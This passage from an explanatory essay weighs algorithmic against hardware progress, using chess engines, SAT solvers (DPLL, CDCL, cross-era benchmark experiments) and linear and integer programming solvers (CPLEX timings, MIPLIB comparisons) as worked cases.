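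Whether to count this compute against the algorithm depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone measuring how little compute a machine needs to play chess today can ignore it, because developers train an evaluation once and millions of people use the result. But it must be included in an estimate of what the programmers of 1995 could have achieved with better ideas, because they had no way to produce billions of evaluated positions. Christiano wanted an estimate of this second kind and put learned evaluations in the same class as books and tables.

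A reader objected that this leaves out the most important development. In Go, the neural engine KataGo plays at a strong amateur level even when it examines a single line of play per move. Older programs can't match that even on large computing clusters. The reader attributed this mainly to hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods were comparatively old, and that seems right. A comparison that counts only the compute used during play will attribute to software a gain that required modern hardware.

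Stockfish 8 has no neural network, but its development still depended on modern hardware. Its developers tuned its hand-written formula by playing huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers. One of their tests for NNUE in 2020 took 60,000 games, which at half a minute per game is about three weeks on a single modern processor core. Judging by the speeds in Hippke's and the developers' benchmarks, a Pentium III from 1999 would have needed about a year for the same test, and Stockfish has gone through thousands of changes. Part of the 50-fold saving over Fritz therefore comes from experiments that would have taken too long to run in 1995.

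## SAT solvers on a 1999 and a 2019 computer

Hippke could run only some of the four combinations with chess engines. Researchers who study the satisfiability problem, or SAT, have run them all. SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. Here is a small formula with four variables:

(¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (a ∨ b)

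The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause, and the variables in it, with or without a ¬, are its literals. The formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal. Setting a to false and b to true satisfies all five clauses, whatever c and d are. With a sixth clause, (a ∨ ¬b), no assignment of values would satisfy the formula, and a solver would have to prove that. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and the formulas can have millions of clauses.

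### Backtracking and clause learning

In the early 1990s, most solvers that could prove a formula unsatisfiable used DPLL, a method named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver guesses a value for one variable and then applies unit propagation, which means it looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal has to be true, so the solver sets it, which may force more values in other clauses. If every literal in a clause becomes false, the solver undoes its latest guess and tries the other value.

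Suppose a DPLL solver guesses in alphabetical order and tries true first. With a, b and c true, the first clause forces d to be true, which makes the second clause false. The solver changes c to false, but now the third clause forces d to be true and the fourth clause fails. It goes back to b, sets it to false and reaches the same two dead ends, although b did not cause them. It changes a only after that. With ten irrelevant variables in place of b, it could reach both dead ends 1,024 times.

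Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, avoids the repetition. At the first dead end, a CDCL solver identifies the guesses that caused it, a and c, and adds a new clause, (¬a ∨ ¬c), to rule out that combination for good. It then jumps back past b to the guess for a. The new clause forces c to be false, which leads to the second dead end, and from this the solver learns that a must be false. It never tries a second value for b under the wrong value of a.

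The solver Grasp introduced conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) in 1996, and Chaff made it fast in 2001. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that these techniques solved problems from hardware and software checking up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Learned clauses take up a lot of memory, so modern solvers keep deleting the ones that look least useful.

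### The Time Leap Challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, mainly compares old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one, but it also reports the other two combinations. The old computer has a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. The new one, bought in 2019, has an Intel Xeon running at 3 GHz. Each solver got the same 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem on both machines. The table gives the number of problems solved, as reported in the original paper and in a February 2021 revision.

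| Solver | Year | Pentium III, original | Xeon, original | Pentium III, revised | Xeon, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | excluded | excluded |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | excluded | excluded |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat | 2003 | not included | not included | 38 | 71 |
| Forklift | 2003 | not included | not included | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
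| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |

In the original results, old solvers solve an average of 27 more problems on the new computer than on the old one, and new solvers solve 97 more. The new computer also moves Siege from last to first among the old solvers and reverses the order of the three new ones. At face value, this is strong evidence that newer solvers suit newer machines.

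Some of it came from faulty programs. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" because the original paper did not check the solvers' answers. On one unsatisfiable problem, zChaff reports a solution within a tenth of a second without making a single guess, and Grasp also gets it wrong. Such instant wrong answers would count as solved on either machine, which may be why Grasp seemed to gain almost nothing from faster hardware.

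The revised *Time Leap Challenge* checks the answers, leaves out both solvers and adds Jerusat and Forklift. It also runs the Xeon at its base speed of 2.6 GHz. With the new computer, an old solver now solves 49 more problems and a new one 94 more, so the difference is smaller than before but still large. The new solvers' ranking no longer fully reverses between the machines, because Glucose comes first on both. The original reversal was never solid, because the new solvers were only two and five problems apart on the Xeon. Even on the same Pentium III, the counts for the four solvers tested in both versions differ by one to six problems from one version to the other.

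New solvers on the old computer do about as well as old solvers on the new one. In the original comparison, the new solvers on the Pentium III solve 94 problems on average, and the old ones on the Xeon solve 80. The revised averages are 92 and 91. Fichte and colleagues, who include all three authors of the experiment, later wrote that "algorithmic progress dominates", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Software still has the faster yearly rate of improvement, since its nearly equal gain in the revised comparison took 13 to 16 years, compared with 20 for hardware.

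The old programs were also at a disadvantage on the new machine. Siege survives only in compiled form, so nobody can recompile it for a newer processor. When compiled as 64-bit programs, other old solvers often solved fewer problems or crashed, so Fichte, Hecher and Szeider used 32-bit versions.

### Solved problems and speed

Like Elo ratings, counts of solved problems can suggest adaptation where there is none. Suppose one solver needs 100, 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 seconds for four problems on the old machine, and another needs 100, 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000. A machine ten times as fast cuts all these times to a tenth. With a limit of 900 seconds, the first solver then solves four problems instead of one, while the second still solves only one. The gain depends on how many problems took between 900 and 9,000 seconds on the old machine.

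The ceiling of 200 problems has the opposite effect, because it limits how much the new solvers can gain. An example is the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that picks the fastest member of a group for each problem. In the revision, the old group's virtual best solver solves 53 problems on the old machine and 134 on the new one, while the new group's solves 124 and 198. By this measure the apparent adaptation disappears, since the new machine adds 81 problems for the old group and 74 for the new group, which could have gained at most 76.

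One result can be converted into compute, using Christiano's match at the old budget. Forklift on the Xeon and Glucose on the Pentium III each solve 105 problems, so Glucose makes up for the machines' entire difference in speed. Their clock speeds differ by a factor of 5.6, but the real difference is probably larger because newer processors do more per clock cycle.

Matching the two solvers at the new budget would mean running Forklift on the Xeon until it solved 188 problems, as many as Glucose solves there. The paper doesn't report such a run, but it looks feasible. If the Xeon is 20 times as fast as the Pentium III, and Glucose's advantage is the same at both budgets, Forklift should solve 188 problems with 20 times the time limit, or five hours per problem. Running it on the 95 problems it left unsolved would take at most 20 days on one processor core. If it still solved fewer than 188,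 Glucose's advantage would have to be larger at the new budget.

The choice of problems also affects the comparison. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider rejected a set from the early 1990s because Glucose solved nearly every problem in under a second, and recent competition problems because many were too big for the old machine. They used a medium-difficulty set from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Leaving out the biggest problems probably understates the advantage of new solvers on new hardware. But researchers have often tuned solvers on this set, which could only have helped the newer ones.

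The equal memory limit of 512 MB excludes another part of hardware progress. That was about the most an Intel PC had in 2002, while the Xeon machine had 128 GB. Doubling the limit to 1 GB made little difference for the solvers tested, but the limit would matter more with larger problems. In the museum's runs, listed in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), a champion solver from 2021 used up to about 8.6 GB on a problem from the 2022 competition.

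### A champion that does badly on the old machine

MapleSat19 won the main international contest for solvers in 2019. In the revised results, it solves 72 problems on the Pentium III, fewer than the 83 solved by MiniSat, a compact solver from 2008. On the Xeon, MapleSat19 solves more, 187 to 173. The original paper shows the same reversal (77 to 84 on the Pentium III and 195 to 178 on the Xeon), so it looks more reliable than the one among the three new solvers. CaDiCaL, also from 2019, beats MiniSat on both machines, so the reversal doesn't apply to all modern solvers.

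The result surprised the authors, who have no good explanation for it. They suspect MapleSat19's rules for learning clauses and restarting the search, its strong tuning towards modern hardware, and its advanced data structures, which may depend on large caches (fast memory next to the processor). They also suspected that it runs out of memory, because it keeps a record even of learned clauses that it has deleted, but they did not see it run out. The 2019 version of another solver, Lingeling, is similarly weak on the Pentium III, where it solves 67 problems.

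A small compute budget alone might explain it. Modern solvers alternate between search strategies, and the best time to switch depends on how long they have. Biere and colleagues describe a 2016 relative of MapleSat19 that switches strategy after 2,500 seconds, half of the 5,000 allowed in recent competitions. Shortly after the switch, it solves many more of the problems from 2002. With a 900-second limit, it would never switch. MapleSat19 switches more often and on a fixed schedule, but if that schedule counts search steps, a slow processor completes less of it in 900 seconds.

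One could test why MapleSat19 lost on the Pentium III by running it and MiniSat on the Xeon, with the time limit reduced in proportion to the machines' speeds. If MapleSat19 still lost, the likely cause would be the small computing budget. If it won, its loss on the Pentium III would more likely be due to something about that machine, such as its caches.

### Fitting a solver to a processor

CDCL solvers spend most of their time on unit propagation, which needs little arithmetic but reads clauses scattered across memory, so their speed depends on the kind of memory a computer has. When Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested machines with AMD processors, the number of problems solved depended on whether 8 or 32 cores were running at once, because the cores share the connections to memory.

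Chaff's designers took the computer into account from the start. A simple solver counts the literals in each clause that are not yet false, and updates the count whenever one becomes false. Chaff watches only two literals per clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another literal to watch, and if there is none, the clause either forces a value or is false. Chaff can safely ignore a clause with two literals that are not false, because such a clause can't force a value. It also has nothing to restore in the clauses when it backtracks.

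Siege also stores one literal from each watched clause, called a blocking literal, alongside its list of those clauses. If the blocking literal is already true, the clause is satisfied and the solver doesn't have to fetch it from memory. Other cache-aware designs store clauses close together, so that each transfer from main memory brings in more data the solver will soon need. How much these designs help depends on how big the caches are and how much slower main memory is than the caches.

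Huge pages reduce another delay. A computer divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and the processor keeps a short list of where recently used pages are. A solver that jumps around in 512 MB uses up to 131,072 such pages, far more than fit on the list, so the processor must keep looking up their locations. With huge pages of 2 MB, the same memory takes only 256 pages. In the revised experiment, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider turned on huge pages for modern processors with large caches, so the Xeon results may include some benefit from them.

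Inprocessing means interrupting the search to simplify the formula, for instance by removing redundant clauses or eliminating variables. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* notes that it suits modern hardware particularly well, since calculation has become fast compared with memory access. Inprocessing alone can't have held back MapleSat19 and Lingeling, because CaDiCaL also uses it and does well on the Pentium III.

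The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers from several eras in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware, so they provide a check on how much such tuning matters. In the revised results, his DPLL solver solves six problems on each machine. A DPLL variant that looks ahead before each guess goes from 16 to 19, and his CDCL solver goes from 30 to 98. Adding a program that simplifies the formula first takes CDCL from 36 to 111 and leaves DPLL at 12 on both machines. (In the original paper, DPLL with this program had jumped from 4 to 45.)

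The algorithm alone can therefore make a large difference to how much a solver gains from new hardware. Knuth's DPLL solver solves six problems on both machines, while CDCL solves 30 on the old one. So even at the old budget, the compute-equivalent gain of CDCL over DPLL is larger than the speed difference between the machines, though the experiment can't show how much larger.

Knuth's CDCL solver solves 68 more problems on the Xeon than on the Pentium III, while siege solves 53 more. Knuth's solver has no cache-aware algorithms, so this also casts doubt on Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's suggestion that siege gains so much because its cache-aware algorithms benefit from large, fast caches. Siege leads by 13 problems on the Pentium III, but the two solvers are nearly level on the Xeon. If siege's tuning helped at all, it seems to have helped on machines of roughly its own time.

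### Thirty years of winners on one machine

For *The SAT Museum*, Biere and colleagues collected most of the competition winners since 2002, plus Grasp and the winner of the first contest, in 1992. They repaired the old programs, compiled most of them with a modern compiler, and ran them all on the same type of server from 2016, with 5,000 seconds and 127 GB of memory per problem. To see whether recent problems favour recent solvers, they used six sets of competition problems dating from 2002 to 2022. The table gives the number of problems solved in two of these sets.

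| Solver | 2011 problems (of 300) | 2022 problems (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 159 | 147 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 235 | 245 |
| Kissat (2021) | 245 | 284 |

Newer solvers generally do better on all six sets. Performance jumped around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search, and again in the late 2010s. How much solvers improved depends on the problems. Kissat solves 2.4 times as many problems as Chaff in the 2011 set and six times as many in the 2022 set.

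Developers also tune their solvers on earlier competitions. The 2022 winner solves six more of the 2021 problems than the 2021 winner does, but three fewer of the 2022 problems, which its developers had not seen. These differences are small but consistent with such tuning.

A museum with one machine covers only one of the two hardware columns in a cross-era test. It shows how much better the newer software is on a 2016 server, including any benefit from fitting the software to such servers. MapleSat19's lead over the 2008 version of MiniSat looks like steady progress in the museum, but the order reverses on a Pentium III, which no one would expect from the museum's results. The old solvers also get resources that their developers could not have planned for. For example, Grasp used about 84 GB of memory on one of the 2022 problems.

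The measured improvement also depends on the scoring method. *GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) states that the 2025 competition winner is only about twice as good as the 2006 winner by PAR-2 score. This score is the average running time, with every unsolved problem counted as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. The museum's 2022 results give a similar ratio of 1.9, with MiniSat from 2006 scoring about 6,650 seconds and Kissat from 2021 about 3,560. But a problem that would have taken MiniSat a year also counts as 10,000 seconds, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much the compute needed to solve a given problem has fallen.

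### Many processors and graphics chips

The Time Leap Challenge tested only single-core solvers because the old PCs had only one core. It therefore leaves out the added cores that account for most of the growth in computers since the mid-2000s. The usual ways to use many cores are to run differently configured solvers side by side or to split the formula into parts. Splitting is difficult with CDCL because a clause learned in one part may save work in another, so the solvers have to keep exchanging clauses. In 2023, Fichte and colleagues wrote that SAT solving had not yet benefited from massive parallelism.

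Two recent systems combine graphics processors (GPUs) with ordinary processors. The GPU improves many candidate solutions at once by treating the formula as an optimisation problem, as in training a neural network. CDCL solvers on ordinary cores then start from the values to which the GPU assigns the most confidence. *TurboSAT* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used up to two GPUs and 141 processor threads. It can't prove that a problem is unsatisfiable, but it solved 165 of the 179 satisfiable problems from the 2024 competition within 5,000 seconds, 22 more than CaDiCaL alone.

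*GaloisSAT* uses GPUs together with many processor threads. With 100 threads, it solved all 179 satisfiable problems, compared with 157 for Kissat, and its PAR-2 score was 8.4 times better. With 128 threads, it solved 178 of 214 unsatisfiable problems, compared with 167 for Kissat, but its score was only 1.29 times better. These are real reductions in waiting time, but they don't establish that it used less compute, because Kissat ran on one thread in both tests. Extra threads alone don't explain the gain on unsatisfiable problems, because when Kim and colleagues split the formulas on arbitrary variables instead of those the GPU picked, the result was worse than not splitting them at all.

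Christopher and Gretton (2026) moved a different search method, local search, to GPUs. Their solver, described in *Accelerated Fourier SAT*, handles a broader class of logical constraints. Its throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of chips, but they measure its improvement against an earlier prototype of the same method.

Unit propagation itself is harder to move to a GPU, because Chaff's watched literals suit ordinary processors. GPUs need to run many similar operations at once, but with watched literals, the solver searches for a replacement literal for a different length of time and in different places for each clause. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026), in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*, found no earlier SAT work in which GPU propagation beat watched literals on an ordinary processor.

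Their own program uses counting, an approach that most solvers abandoned after Chaff. For each clause, it stores the number of literals that are not yet false and the sum of their identification numbers. A clause with literals 2, 9 and 12 starts with a count of 3 and a sum of 23. When literals 2 and 9 become false, the count falls to 1 and the sum to 12, which identifies the literal that must now be true. Each update is the same short operation and never requires reading the clause. The program updates far more clauses than a program that uses watched literals, but the work suits a GPU much better.

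With this method, the program generates random solutions for testing chip designs faster than a CDCL-based program on an ordinary processor, with average speedups of 83 to 1,571 times across the groups of tests. This task is unusually easy to divide, because the GPU can follow thousands of independent guesses and discard any that reach a dead end. A solver that has to prove a formula unsatisfiable needs to learn from its dead ends, so it can't discard them.

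## Linear and integer programming solvers, 1987 to 2020

Airlines, refineries and power companies plan their operations with linear and integer programs. Software companies sell solvers for these problems, and developers have timed old versions against new ones for decades. Several well-known claims that algorithms have improved as much as computers, or more, come from these timings. But nearly all of the timings compare old and new solvers on one modern computer. The SAT experiment also ran new solvers on an old computer, and nobody seems to have done this for linear and integer programming.

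### A small example

A linear program asks for the cheapest combination of some quantities, where the cost and all the requirements are sums of those quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, illustrates this with a diet of potatoes and beans, a tiny version of a problem that the economist George Stigler published in 1945. In a variant of that example, a bag of either food costs $1. A bag of potatoes contains two units of one nutrient and one of another, a bag of beans contains one and two, and the diet needs at least four units of each. With p bags of potatoes and b bags of beans, the task is to

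minimise p + b, subject to 2p + b ≥ 4, p + 2b ≥ 4, p ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

The best solution is 1⅓ bags of each, for $2.67. If the shop sells only whole bags, the problem becomes an integer program. (It is a mixed-integer program if only some quantities have to be whole.) Rounding both quantities down gives too little food, and rounding both up costs $4. The best answer is one bag of one food and two of the other, for $3.

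George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, relies on the fact that the permitted solutions form a region with flat sides, and that if there is a best solution, at least one corner is a best solution. In the example, the corners are four bags of potatoes, four bags of beans, and 1⅓ bags of each. The method starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a cheaper one, and stops when no neighbouring corner is cheaper. A variant from 1954, the dual simplex method, starts from a point that costs less than any permitted solution and repairs the violated requirements step by step. It is useful when someone adds a requirement to a problem the solver has already solved.

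The barrier method, which became practical around 1990, goes through the inside of the region instead. It adds a penalty that grows without limit near the sides, and then shrinks the penalty in stages. In the example, it minimises

p + b − μ [ln(2p + b − 4) + ln(p + 2b − 4) + ln p + ln b]

for smaller and smaller values of μ. The best point is 2.87 bags of each food when μ is 1, 1.44 when μ is 0.1 and 1.343 when μ is 0.01. The method usually takes only a few dozen steps, but in each of them it has to solve a large system of equations. It also stops just short of a corner, so solvers normally finish with a procedure called crossover, which reaches an exact corner by simplex-like steps.

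Solvers handle integer programs by branch and bound. They first solve the problem without the whole-number requirement. In the example, this gives a cost of $2.67, so no whole-number solution can cost less. Since 1⅓ bags of potatoes are not allowed, the solver creates two new linear programs, one with p ≤ 1 and one with p ≥ 2. The cheapest solution to each uses whole numbers and costs $3, so the search ends. In larger problems, the solver splits the new programs (nodes) again, forming a tree. It can discard any node whose cheapest solution costs more than the best whole-number solution found so far.

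A well-chosen extra constraint can make the tree unnecessary. Adding the two nutrient requirements together gives 3p + 3b ≥ 8, so p + b must be at least 2⅔. Because the bags must be whole, p + b must be at least 3. With this constraint included, the simplex method ends at a whole-number corner straight away. Such constraints, called cutting planes, are one of the main reasons modern solvers need fewer nodes.

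### Solvers and their machines before 2000

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives early examples of co-adaptation. LP/90/94, the first commercial program to use branch and bound, ran on an IBM 7094 in the 1960s. That computer had only tape storage, so the program had to follow each branch to the bottom before it could back up, which Bixby considers very inefficient. Later machines let programmers choose the next node more cleverly. In the 1970s, programmers wrote solvers almost entirely in assembler, which is specific to one kind of processor, and tuned them closely to that processor.

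In a 1986 comparison that Bixby cites, LINDO, a solver for the IBM PC, took 166 times as long on a set of linear programs as IBM's MPSX/370 did on a mainframe. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was only about 15 times as fast as the PC, so the difference in machine speed leaves a factor of about 11 unexplained. Tuning probably explains only part of that factor, because MPSX/370 may also have had better algorithms.

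The largest single advance in integer programming did not depend on new hardware. In 1998, version 6.5 of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, was more than ten times as fast as its predecessor on the same computer. Its developers had gone through some thirty years of published theory and added as many ideas as they could, including cutting planes. Researchers had already built some of these methods into commercial solvers in 1983 and 1987 and solved practical problems that seemed hopeless with plain branch and bound, so users in the late 1980s could have had part of this gain on the computers they owned. Bixby, who founded CPLEX, blames the delay on stagnation while a few older solvers dominated the field.

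### Timing every version on one computer

Bixby's best-known result is that linear programming became about a million times faster between 1987 and 2001, with three orders of magnitude from faster machines and another three from better algorithms (recounted in Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*). A speedup of a million reduces a year of computing to about half a minute. Bixby's update for 1988 to 2004 gives factors of 1,600 for machines and 3,300 for algorithms, or 5.3 million combined. For each test problem, Bixby used the fastest of the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods.

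For integer programs, Bixby recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX in late 2007, going back to 1991, and ran them on identical computers, giving each version 30,000 seconds per problem on 1,892 practical problems. Multiplying the average gains from each version to the next gave a total gain of more than 29,000-fold. But Koch and colleagues report that when Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly on 1,734 problems, the average gain was only 68-fold.

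The time limit probably explains much of this difference. Within 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version solved 15% of problems and the 2007 version solved 67%. As with the SAT solvers' penalty scores, a direct comparison hides most of the gain on the hardest problems. Bixby's chain avoids some of this loss because each link uses only problems that at least one of the two versions can solve. But Bixby rightly calls the 29,000 "projected", because it depends on the assumption that the gains of the early 1990s, measured on problems solvable then, also apply to the harder ones that only later versions could solve.

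Other timings of CPLEX showed larger gains on harder problems. From 1997 to 2002, it became on average about 12 times faster on integer programs, and 528 times faster on those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. This looks like scale dependence, though selection accounts for some of it. Merely reordering the constraints can greatly change a solver's running time, so the problems that took more than 27 hours will include many on which the old version happened to be unusually slow. The new version won't necessarily be slow on the same ones.

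Sorting problems by size avoids that bias. From 1997 to 2001, linear programs became 2.3 times faster to solve on average, but those with more than 500,000 constraints became over 20 times faster. These results are better evidence that the gain depends on scale, and they agree with what Sherry and Thompson found from formulas.

### The planning model that became 43 million times faster

The most quoted figure in this field comes from a single problem. In 2010, *Designing a Digital Future*, a report by the US president's science advisers, described a production planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Citing Martin Grötschel, the report attributed a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

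The timings behind it come from Bixby's slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. All three used Dantzig's primal simplex method, so the gain came from better ways of carrying out its steps.

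Nobody seems to have measured the 82 years. The figure looks like the Pentium 4 time of 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000, an estimate of hardware progress, which gives 81.6 years. A typical PC from 1988 probably couldn't have attempted the calculation, because storing a single eight-byte number for each variable takes almost 13 MB, more memory than such a machine had. Even in 1999, a PC with 512 MB could only just handle a linear program with 1.7 million variables.

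The figure of 43,500 measures software progress on a 2002 computer, but for one unusually favourable problem. It is 13 times the average gain of 3,300 that Bixby reports for nearly the same period.

In his slides, Bixby also asks whether it is better to solve an integer program with today's solver on a 1991 machine or with a 1991 solver on today's machine. In 2015, he answered that the new solver on the old machine would be about 400 times faster. In a later version of *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) reduces this to about 300. Both figures seem to be calculated by dividing the software gain by the hardware gain, rather than measured. The slides put the total software gain since 1991 at a factor of 1.1 million in 2015 and 1.3 million in 2017, and dividing these by 400 and 300 gives plausible hardware gains of about 2,750 and 4,300. If so, the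 calculation relies on the assumption that a modern solver would be as far ahead of a 1991 solver on a 1991 machine as it is on a modern one, which is what a cross-era test is meant to find out. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016) wrote in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* that they knew of no experiment in which anyone had deliberately run a new algorithm on a much older machine.

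### Twenty years of solvers on one PC

Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and Vanaret carried out the most careful recent comparison. They ran old and new solvers on a PC with an eight-core Intel i7 processor and 64 GB of memory. The old solvers were CPLEX 7 (2000), Xpress 14 (2002) and, for linear programs only, MOSEK 3 (2003). The new ones were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi from 2019 and 2020, plus MOSEK and COPT for linear programs. For each problem, they compared the fastest time from each group, treating each group as a single "virtual best" solver.

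The old and new groups of solvers both solved 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 integer programs within 24 hours. On the problems both groups solved, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs. These figures are essentially geometric means, in which gains of 10 and 1,000 average to 100. Over 20 years, the speedups correspond to improvements of about 12% and 22% a year.

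To measure hardware progress, Koch and colleagues ran old code on the i7 and on a Pentium III from about 2001. Across 33 linear programs, the barrier method in CPLEX 7 ran 16 to nearly 47 times faster on the i7, and 21 times faster on average. They also tested CPLEX's network simplex code, which solves problems about flows through networks and had apparently not changed in 20 years. Their slides about the study show that an average problem took 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 on the i7, a speedup of about 20 times. The 2019 version of CPLEX also took 56 seconds on the i7, so newer compilers had not helped. When a memory-heavy program kept the other cores busy, the time on the i7 rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to about 10 times.

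Multiplying the hardware factor of 20 by 9 and 50 gives total speed-ups of 180 and 1,000. These totals are reasonable if the factor of 20 also holds for the old solvers on the other test problems. They combine the gain from moving the old software to the new machine with the gain from then switching to the new software, so they don't require the missing measurement of new software on the old machine. That measurement is needed to divide the speed-up between algorithms and hardware. Saying that algorithms contributed 50 and hardware 20 assumes that the two factors are independent, so that the new solvers would also have been 50 times faster than the old ones on the Pentium III. If they would have been only 25 times faster there, half of the 50 depends on modern hardware.

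At least some of the measured algorithmic progress depends on newer hardware. For integer programs, the old solvers could use only one core, while the new ones could use one or eight, whichever was faster. The hardware tests also used one core, so any time the new solvers saved by using the other seven counts as algorithmic progress, although it would vanish on a single-core Pentium III. The old solvers were also available only as 32-bit executables that nobody could recompile, so they could not use the new processor's vector instructions.

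Koch and colleagues timed nine integer programs with the old solvers on the Pentium III and the new ones on the i7.

| Problem | Speed-up | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 33 | 54 | 1.62 | 131 | 24 |
| mas76 | 57 | 198 | 3.50 | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| neos-1122047 | 62 | 79 | 1.28 | 64 | 1 |
| mod011 | 160 | 926 | 5.77 | 16,671 | 3,288 |
| air05 | 209 | 440 | 2.11 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
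| qiu | 935 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
| cap6000 | 2,680 | 268 | 0.10 | 16,768 | 1 |
| bell5 | 13,700 | 411 | 0.03 | 687,056 | 915 |
| neos1171737 | 43,725 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 28,354 | 1 |

The geometric mean is about 570, which is compatible with 1,000 given such a spread. For someone with a particular problem to solve, the spread is probably more useful than the mean. On nw04, the old and new solvers both take about two seconds on the i7, so nearly all of the gain comes from hardware. On neos1171737, hardware accounts for a factor of perhaps 20 and software for more than 2,000. The three largest gains occur where the new solver needs almost no search tree. But air05 became 209 times faster with slightly more nodes than before, so the gains don't come only from smaller trees.

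The slowest of the new solvers takes 45 seconds to solve mas76 on one core of the i7. The best old solver took 198 seconds on the Pentium III. If the usual hardware factor applied, it would take about ten seconds on the i7, making it faster than that new solver despite being twenty years older.

### Problems that the old solvers never finished

The factor of 50 leaves out the problems where progress was greatest. MIPLIB 2017, the main public collection of integer programs, has 240 problems in its benchmark set. For 149 of these, no old solver could finish within a day, even on the i7, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues warn against dividing a day by 104 seconds to get a speed-up of 830, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

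Unsolved problems make it easy to produce any speed-up one likes by changing the time limit and the penalty for failing to solve them. The table gives the apparent gain on MIPLIB 2017 under different choices of both.

| Time counted for an unsolved problem | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

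Suppose the new solvers take ten seconds for a problem that the old ones never finish. For the same software, the measured gain is 360-fold with a one-hour limit, 8,640-fold with a 24-hour limit and 864,000-fold with the heaviest penalty.

A penalty score had the opposite effect in the SAT museum, where it made 15 years of progress look like a factor of 1.9. Neither the older nor the newer solver could solve many of the problems in that collection, so both received the same penalty for them. Koch and colleagues left out the problems that the new solvers did not solve in six hours.

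More computing time would have helped the old solvers little. Allowing them 24 hours per problem instead of two, or twelve times as much compute, added only 14 problems to the number they could solve. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch saw the same pattern with SIP, an academic solver from the 1990s. A newer computer ran it about 30 times faster than a Sun workstation from its own time, but with an hour per problem it solved only about 46 of the 59 test problems, up from 41 in 1998. An old solver would need an enormous amount of compute to match a modern one's results on MIPLIB, so Christiano's match at the new budget cannot be measured here.

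The match at the old budget is easier to estimate. The old solvers failed to solve 149 problems within a day on the i7, and the new ones solved 123 of these in less than ten minutes each. On the Pentium III, which has a twentieth of the speed, the old solvers would have needed more than 20 days for each problem. The new ones would need less than 3 hours and 20 minutes if they used one core of the i7, and less than 27 hours if they kept all eight busy. Modern software should therefore be at least 18 times faster on these problems even on the old machine. If the move to that machine slowed it three times as much as it slowed the old software, it would still be six times faster.

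This estimate assumes that the problems would fit in the old machine's memory, though the largest might not. But it suggests that much of the progress in integer programming would have been useful in 2001. In SAT solving, by contrast, the 2019 champion lost to a 2008 solver on a Pentium III.

### Memory, cores and the barrier method

Linear programming depends more on the kind of computer. Koch and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the old solvers can eventually solve the same linear programs as the new ones if the problems are not too large. The two generations differ most on large problems. A 32-bit program can address at most 4 GB of memory, however much the computer has. The move to 64-bit programs removed this limit. Koch and colleagues consider that move the main advance in linear programming over the period, particularly in combination with barrier methods that use many cores.

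One example is zib03, a linear program with 19.7 million constraints and 29.1 million variables that became public in January 2008. The simplex method was unsuitable, and the barrier method needed about 256 GB of memory, which few people had at the time. In April 2009, Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX by keeping much of the data outside main memory. The solve took 139 days on eight threads, with about 60 steps of 56 hours each. With modern solvers and a machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory, it takes 16.5 hours.

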